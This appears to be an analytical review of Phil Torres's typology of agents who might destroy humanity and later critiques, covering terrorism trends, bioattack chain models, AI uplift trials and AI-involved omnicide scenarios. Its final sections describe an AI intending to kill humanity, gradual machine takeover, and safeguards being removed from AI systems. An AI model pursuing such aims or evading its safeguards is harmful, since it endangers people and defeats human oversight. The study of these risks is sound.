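Torres also predicted that apocalyptic terrorism and ecoterrorism would "increase nontrivially in the coming decades", and that attacks by people with private grievances might become more common too. He expected this partly because of external conditions, including environmental damage, religious demography and rapid technological change, and partly because of the attackers' own beliefs, such as those about sacred or symbolic dates.

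Torres called climate change and biodiversity loss "context risks", meaning that their main effect is to change the danger from other threats. Drought, food shortages and mass migration would make wars and terrorist attacks more likely. Desperate people might bully one another more, which would create more grievances, and a sudden ecological collapse might drive environmental activists to violence. Disasters could also strengthen the belief that the world is ending, since many religions prophesy floods, famine and disease as signs of the end.

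Torres's main evidence that this was already happening came from Syria. Citing a 2015 study by Colin Kelley and colleagues, Torres drew "a straight line of causation" from climate change to the Syrian drought of 2007–2010 and the civil war that began in 2011. The Islamic State then grew stronger during that war.

Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, examined each step and found little good evidence for any of them. The north-east did have a drought, and 2007/08 was the driest year on record at two weather stations there. But Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had above-average rainfall in the same period, and Dara'a, where mass protests took hold, had close to its average. Official estimates put migration from the north-east in 2008 and 2009 at 40,000 to 60,000 families, perhaps 200,000 to 500,000 people, well below the 1.5 or 2 million that commentators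 often claimed. The government had just removed subsidies for fuel and fertilizer, which probably did more than the drought to drive farmers away. Only one of 32 interviews with Syrian refugees included a claim that these migrants had taken part in the early unrest.

Selby and colleagues thought it impossible to demonstrate that climate change played no part in the war, and they did not draw that conclusion. Later evidence about farming strengthens their case. In *UN University Report Challenges Climate Change as Sole Trigger*, which presents a 2025 report, the United Nations University described satellite images in which cropland activity had returned to a near-record high by 2010, a year before the war.

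Hsiang and Burke (2025), in *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, combined Kelley's estimate that human influence explained 44 percent of the rainfall deficit with the average effect of drought on conflict in other studies. They estimated that the human contribution to the drought had raised Syria's risk of conflict by about 3.6 percent (90 percent confidence interval: 1.1 to 7.3 percent). This is a relative increase, so a 20 percent risk of war would become about 20.7 percent.

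The estimate assumes that Syria responds to drought like a typical country, and it relies on climate modelling that Selby and colleagues dispute. It leaves out unusual heat, which Hsiang and Burke thought had probably also raised the risk. They expect such effects to grow as the climate changes, which gives Torres's general forecast some support. But the estimated effect is a small increase in an already high risk, which is very different from a straight line of causation.

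### Would more believers mean more violence?

The demographic argument starts from a Pew Research Center projection that more than 60 percent of humanity would be Christian or Muslim by 2050. Torres reasoned that if the proportion of extremists stayed the same, their number would rise sharply, though Torres conceded that there would also be more "good guys". But world population was about 7.4 billion in 2016, so growth to 9.3 billion would add only about a quarter to any group whose share of humanity stayed constant.

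Torres also cited surveys to show how common apocalyptic belief already was. Pew found that 41 percent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and that 83 percent of respondents in Afghanistan expected the Mahdi, Islam's messianic figure, in their lifetime. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, an earlier 2016 article in *Skeptic* magazine, Torres wrote that most such believers pose no immediate danger, and that the worrying ones are those who think they have a duty to help bring about the end.

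A forecast that apocalyptic terrorism will grow depends on what counts as apocalyptic terrorism. Meggitt (2020), in *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"*, found that scholars use the term in three ways. Some mean only that an attack is catastrophic or threatens human existence. Others also include features such as a hope of bringing in a new world. A third group traces the attackers' ideas to ancient apocalyptic writings.

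Meggitt, a scholar of religion at Cambridge, also objected to the assumption that apocalyptic belief leads to violence. He argued that such belief can support the existing order, citing the long history of the Jehovah's Witnesses. He added that violent apocalyptic groups often do the most harm when belief is fading and members are starting to leave. If he is right, the number of believers is a poor guide to the amount of violence.

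Meggitt's targets included Frances Flannery's 2016 book on apocalyptic terrorism, an important source for Torres on ecoterrorists and American militias. Flannery had noted that the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik quoted the Book of Revelation in his manifesto, and she took this as evidence that Revelation still inspires hatred. Meggitt pointed out that it was the only quotation from Revelation in 1,518 pages, and that Breivik had quoted Tennyson's poems just as often.

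Torres's distinction between believers who wait for the end and those who try to cause it answers part of this criticism. In his longer article, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, Meggitt recommended that scholars define the term more narrowly if they would not give it up. But the polls and population projections Torres cites count believers of every kind, so they can't show whether the dangerous minority will grow.

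The argument from technology has even less evidence behind it. Torres expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to change society so much that some people would see the changes as apocalyptic, and quoted Juergensmeyer's remark that "radical change breeds radical religion". Torres claimed that earlier technological revolutions had inspired religious fanaticism but did not name any.

### Dates to watch

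Torres expected apocalyptic feeling in the Islamic world to rise in 2076, which roughly corresponds to the year 1500 in the Islamic calendar. His precedent was 1979, the Islamic year 1400, when Iran had its revolution and an armed group claiming to have the Mahdi with it seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca. He also pointed to 2039, the 1,200th anniversary of the Mahdi's disappearance according to Twelver Shia Muslims. The thousandth anniversary had brought unrest that eventually led to the Baha'i faith.

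The evidence for 2076 is weaker than it looks. The Islamic year 1400 began in November 1979, which fits the seizure of the mosque, but the revolution had already succeeded in February.

For the United States, Torres chose 19 April, the date when the first battles of the American Revolutionary War were fought in 1775 and the Waco siege ended with many deaths in 1993. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City on that date in 1995. The Columbine attackers reportedly planned to strike on 19 April too, but waited until the next day, Hitler's birthday. Torres added 15 April, the deadline for American tax returns. With so many significant dates in the same month, some attacks will fall near one of them by chance.

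McVeigh's choice suggests that people planning violence may prefer a symbolic date, which is useful for the police to know. But 19 April occurs every year, so the anniversary can't explain why attacks would become more frequent over the decades.

### The forecast after ten years

Torres gave no figures for the expected increase, and ten years is a short time to judge a forecast about decades. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, deaths from terrorism have so far fallen from a peak of 10,882 in 2015, the year before Torres's paper, to 5,582 in 2025, the lowest number since at least 2007.

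Religious groups remain the deadliest, as Torres expected. The Islamic State and three other jihadist organizations caused about 70 percent of terrorism deaths in 2025. Deaths in the Middle East and North Africa had fallen by 95 percent in ten years, although Torres had called the region's unrest "arguably, only a preview of what's to come". The Institute for Economics & Peace warned that new wars could reverse the global decline. In Western countries, deaths rose by 280 percent in 2025, to 57.

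These numbers mostly measure insurgency, since only 1 percent of the deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict. They are little evidence of whether more people now want to destroy humanity. Environmental extremists do not appear in the index's summary, so the summary does not support the prediction that ecoterrorism would grow. But a count of deaths would miss a movement that mainly damaged property.

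## How the typology was revised, used and challenged, 2016 to 2026

Torres revised the original list of five dangerous kinds of agent four months later, in the December 2016 essay. Torres removed rogue states, reasoning that most states, like most terrorists, have goals that require the human species to survive. Torres kept the list at five by adding negative utilitarians, who believe that the ultimate aim of morality is to minimize the total suffering in the universe.

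### Killing everyone out of compassion

The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out a problem with this view in 1958. If only suffering counts, the best possible outcome is no suffering, and a world with nobody in it has none. A consistent negative utilitarian who had the means would seem obliged to become what Smart called a "benevolent world-exploder". Smart meant this as an objection to the theory, but Torres thought somebody might act on it once individuals could obtain powerful weapons.

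This motive differs from the others on the list because it comes from pity. It is also a problem for one remedy Torres suggests in the same essay, moral bioenhancement, which might include making people more empathetic. Someone who wants to end the world because they find other people's pain unbearable doesn't lack empathy, and more of it might strengthen the motive.

Negative utilitarians also have reasons not to attack. Human extinction would leave other animals suffering with nobody who might help them, and an attack that killed only part of humanity would greatly increase suffering. Torres used the second point to predict that such a person would choose a weapon likely to kill everybody or nobody. This prediction assumes that attackers can choose their weapons freely, but Ackerman and Pinson had found that lone actors fit their ambitions to what they can manage.

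Kallenborn and Ackerman thanked Torres for drawing their attention to negative utilitarianism and listed its strong form among three belief systems that might lead a group to try to cause human extinction. As of 2023, they had not seen any violent group explicitly adopt it.

### The book, the articles and the four aims

In 2017 Torres worked the argument into a textbook, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*. The book says that, "under normal circumstances", a technology endangers humanity only when an agent uses it. That qualification restored an allowance for exceptions that Torres had made in February 2016 and removed in August.

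Steven Umbrello reviewed the book warmly in the journal *Futures* (2018), under the title *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*. He called Torres's handling of agents "a bold scholarly achievement" and recommended the book to students and newcomers. His one specific complaint was about the word "posthuman", which transhumanists and posthumanists use for different and often contrary ideas. Umbrello belonged to IEET, the institute that had published the 2016 paper, though he wrote that his views were his own. He described the argument about agents and tools without testing it, so his review is better evidence of the book's clarity than of whether the typology is right.

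Two journal articles followed in 2018. *Who would destroy the world? Omnicidal agents and related phenomena* described real people who had wished for the death of humanity or the destruction of civilization. One was James Ellison, an American militia leader who believed Christ would return only after an apocalyptic race war. By this time Torres had six categories. Negative utilitarians now belonged to a wider class of "misguided" moral actors, and Torres had added hostile extraterrestrials, although nobody can study their motives. "Misguided" meant failing to accept the long-term, transhumanist consequences of classical utilitarianism, a standard Torres later rejected.

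The other article, *Agential risks and information hazards: An unavoidable but dangerous topic?*, discussed whether scholars should publish on this subject at all. An information hazard is a danger that comes from spreading true information. Most of Torres's typology carries little such hazard, because attackers learn nothing useful from how they are classified. Matching motives to weapons is riskier, because an attacker could learn what to look for from the same advice that helps the police.

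By 2023 Torres had come to think that motives were only half of what needed sorting. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a chapter in the proceedings of a Stanford conference, classified agents by four aims:

- killing a large portion of the human population
- destroying civilization
- triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

Torres treated aims and motives as largely independent, so two people could want the same outcome for different reasons. This solves a difficulty in the 2016 paper. Aum Shinrikyo fits the third aim, an apocalyptic war, whether or not its leaders wanted everyone dead, and the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who spoke of millions of deaths, fits the first. The third aim sits awkwardly in the list, though, because people usually want such a war for the sake of what comes after it. None of the four aims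 covers a permanent world tyranny, which was the reason for including rogue states.

The 2023 abstract describes agential risk as an approach that Torres "first proposed in 2018". That is two years too late, since the 2016 paper already had the name, the typology and the doomsday button. But the date fits how other writers have used the work. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite the 2017 book, and later discussions of omnicidal people mostly start from the 2018 articles. The 2016 paper seems to have had little direct influence. It matters mainly as the first full draft of ideas that readers met in a textbook and in journals with a wider academic readership.

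### Superpowers, companies and malevolent leaders

Alexey Turchin responded directly to the 2016 paper, turning Torres's five types into *The map of agents which may create x-risks*. He thought superpowers were a significant omission because they had created most of the global risks of the twentieth century. He also added corporations, because they were leading the development of advanced AI, and people who might build a doomsday weapon for blackmail, perhaps even in a good cause. He also listed researchers who study existential risk, since they might give terrorists ideas.

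Turchin expected the dangerous agents to change as technology advanced, from superpowers to smaller and smaller groups, then to millions of people with home laboratories, and finally to a single superintelligent AI. On this account, Torres had described a later stage and left out the one humanity was already in.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the point more strongly in *Agents of Doom*, a 2021 article for the BBC. He argued that large institutions create most of the danger because nobody else has the resources, and he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all to "secretive, unchecked, power". The United States and Russia hold almost 90 percent of nuclear weapons, which supports his argument.

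The doomsday button hides this problem by giving everyone the same power. In the real world power is very unequal, and the institutions with the most power can cause a catastrophe without wanting one. They may accept the risk for profit or to keep up with a rival. Torres partly addressed this in the 2016 discussion of error, which included states that misjudge their own weapons. But in an arms race, each side may understand the danger perfectly well and still think it worse to stop alone.

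In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examined a case between the two, the cruel individual who gains control of a state. They argued that dictators such as Hitler and Stalin had done some of the worst things in history because they combined institutional power with narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and a talent for manipulation. Such people generally want to rule the world, so Torres's test for omnicidal people would miss them. Althaus and Baumann wanted research on how to detect these traits and keep people who have them out of power. Screening the few candidates for high office is more feasible than screening the whole population for would-be mass murderers, although a dictator is unlikely to submit to it.

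In the 2023 chapter, Torres agreed that Kemp's approach offered an alternative perspective and proposed integrating the two approaches, since humanity has to deal with both kinds of agent. The proposal is reasonable, and the two kinds of agent are linked in practice. Institutions build and store the weapons that an omnicidal person would need, and an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. But the proposal doesn't settle how to divide money and attention between them, which depends on how much a few people can do without an institution's support.

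### How much could a small group do?

Kallenborn and Ackerman identified three ways in which terrorists might cause an existential catastrophe. The most obvious is a direct attempt, either with their own weapons or by provoking states into using theirs. Of existing weapons, they thought only biological ones were plausibly within a terrorist group's reach, but both nature and medicine make it hard for any disease to kill everyone.

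Terrorists might also sabotage humanity's defences against some other danger. For example, if NASA were preparing to deflect an asteroid, a sympathizer inside the agency might delay the launch. The terrorists would then have indirectly helped to kill everyone. Finally, an ordinary terrorist attack might do its worst damage through the government's response. A frightened government might ban research that it later needs to fight a pandemic, or remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system to hunt down the attackers.

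A direct attack would require extraordinary capability. The other two routes require much less but lead to catastrophe only in rare circumstances, such as when an asteroid is already heading for Earth. Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded that the likelihood of terrorism causing existential harm was "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". They called their comparison of the routes preliminary, and it rests on judgment because no such attack has ever succeeded.

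The asteroid example also crosses the boundary that Torres's 2016 paper drew between natural hazards and risks from agents. The asteroid is natural, but in the example a person decides whether it hits.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of independent steps that must all succeed. They assumed that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones and that more powerful actors are more likely to complete each step. In the model, if an attack did occur, a powerful actor was probably responsible, because a weak actor's low chance of success at each step leaves it almost no chance of completing them all.

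A simple version shows why. If *N* attackers each have a chance *s* of completing each of *k* steps, the expected number of successes is *N* × *s*^*k*. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Attackers | Steps | Chance at each step | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 amateurs | 5 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 expert teams | 5 | 60% | about 8 |
| 100,000 amateurs | 5 | 20% | 32 |
| 100,000 amateurs | 3 | 10% | 100 |
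| 100 expert teams | 3 | 60% | about 22 |

The expert teams are the greater danger at first, even though amateurs outnumber the teams a thousand to one. Doubling the amateurs' chance at each step reverses this, because it multiplies their expected successes by 2^5, or 32. Removing two of the steps also reverses it. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. They also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. If amateurs were certain to complete four steps but had only one chance in a million at the fifth, 100,000 of them would produce 0.1 expected successes.

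This arithmetic counts against Torres's claim that agents matter as much as tools. Halving the number of people who would attempt an attack halves the expected number of successes, while halving their chance of success at each of five steps divides it by 32. Where an attack has many difficult steps, keeping them difficult will usually prevent more successful attacks than reducing the number of people who want to try.

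### Does AI help beginners?

AI systems could raise an amateur's chances at several steps at once, so many researchers now worry about lone attackers. Others think this worry is excessive. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes the former US defence official Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, the co-author of the chain model, who complain that AI companies concentrate on a "lone wolf" and neglect states and terrorist groups. By contrast, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of biological terrorism mostly to technical limits, and says that large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

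Two experiments published in February 2026 tested whether AI makes beginners more capable. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks. Participants who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The language model users also beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

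The effect was much smaller when people had to work with their hands. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The participants spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the workflow, a difference of roughly one person. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain those differences too.

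This trial is the better evidence about real attackers, because knowing the correct answer doesn't give anyone steady hands or sterile technique. But it was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same factor applied independently to each of five steps, the chance of completing all five would be multiplied by about 5 (1.4^5). The range would run from about 0.2 to more than 120, so the trial doesn't show whether AI made a five-step project harder or vastly easier. It also tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

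GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tried to estimate the probability of harm from such capabilities. In its model, AI assistance might raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent per year, or from about 1.5 percent to nearly 10 percent over ten years. These figures depend on assumptions about how many people would try, which Torres's typology does not estimate. They also cover epidemics of any serious size, and humanity would survive almost all of these.

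### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The attack came closer than any earlier case to the motive Torres had described in December 2016. The FBI called it an intentional act of terrorism.

Federal prosecutors accused Daniel Park of supplying materials for the bomb. In their criminal complaint, they said that he and Bartkus held anti-natalist and "pro-mortalist" views, meaning that they thought people should not be born and that death was preferable to life. Investigators found records showing that Bartkus had used an AI chat application to look for information about explosives. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested the case against him.

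These beliefs overlap with negative utilitarianism, since both can treat non-existence as a rescue from suffering. The case shows that at least one person was willing to die and endanger others for such a view, but not that he would have killed everyone. He chose a fertility clinic, which is a symbolic target for an anti-natalist, and attacking it could harm only a very small part of humanity.

The AI records show that Bartkus consulted a chatbot, but not that he would have failed without one, because people have made car bombs for decades. Park's alleged role may be more important. Kallenborn and Ackerman were reassured by how hard it is to find several people who share a world-ending ideology, but if the complaint is accurate, Bartkus found a supplier in Park who shared his.

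### Sorting catastrophes by intent

The newest taxonomy in this area, Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts with the catastrophe and classifies it by who, if anyone, intended to kill. It covers only events in which AI helps to kill all or nearly all human beings. Its five categories are events in which nobody intended to kill and those in which the intention belonged to a state, another institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself.

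States and companies, which Turchin and Kemp had wanted to add, are now central. In one of the illustrative stories, robotics companies fight their own governments until one company releases a disease, hoping to bargain with the vaccine. The story about individuals is closer to Torres. Groups of people who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in a simulation until they have removed the points where it might fail. In the chain model, this practice has raised their chance of success at every step. Some of these people want revenge for past evils or an end to suffering, as in Torres's lists, but others want to clear the way for AI to replace humanity.

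The two schemes differ on what counts as intentional. In Torres's scheme, a state that fires too many missiles and accidentally kills everyone has made an error. Critch and Tsimerman would call the outcome intentional, because the state meant to kill somebody. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also responsible for killing bystanders. Their rule is useful for assigning blame, but Torres's is better for prevention, since a government that wants to survive may respond to evidence that its weapons would destroy it too.

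Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional case fits Torres's theory least well. In their story, robots gradually take over work, trade and politics, often with public approval. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels for machines, and most people starve. The machines kill some protesters, but nobody intends to end humanity, and no single accident causes its end. The story has many agents and tools, but asking who would press a doomsday button would not identify the danger.
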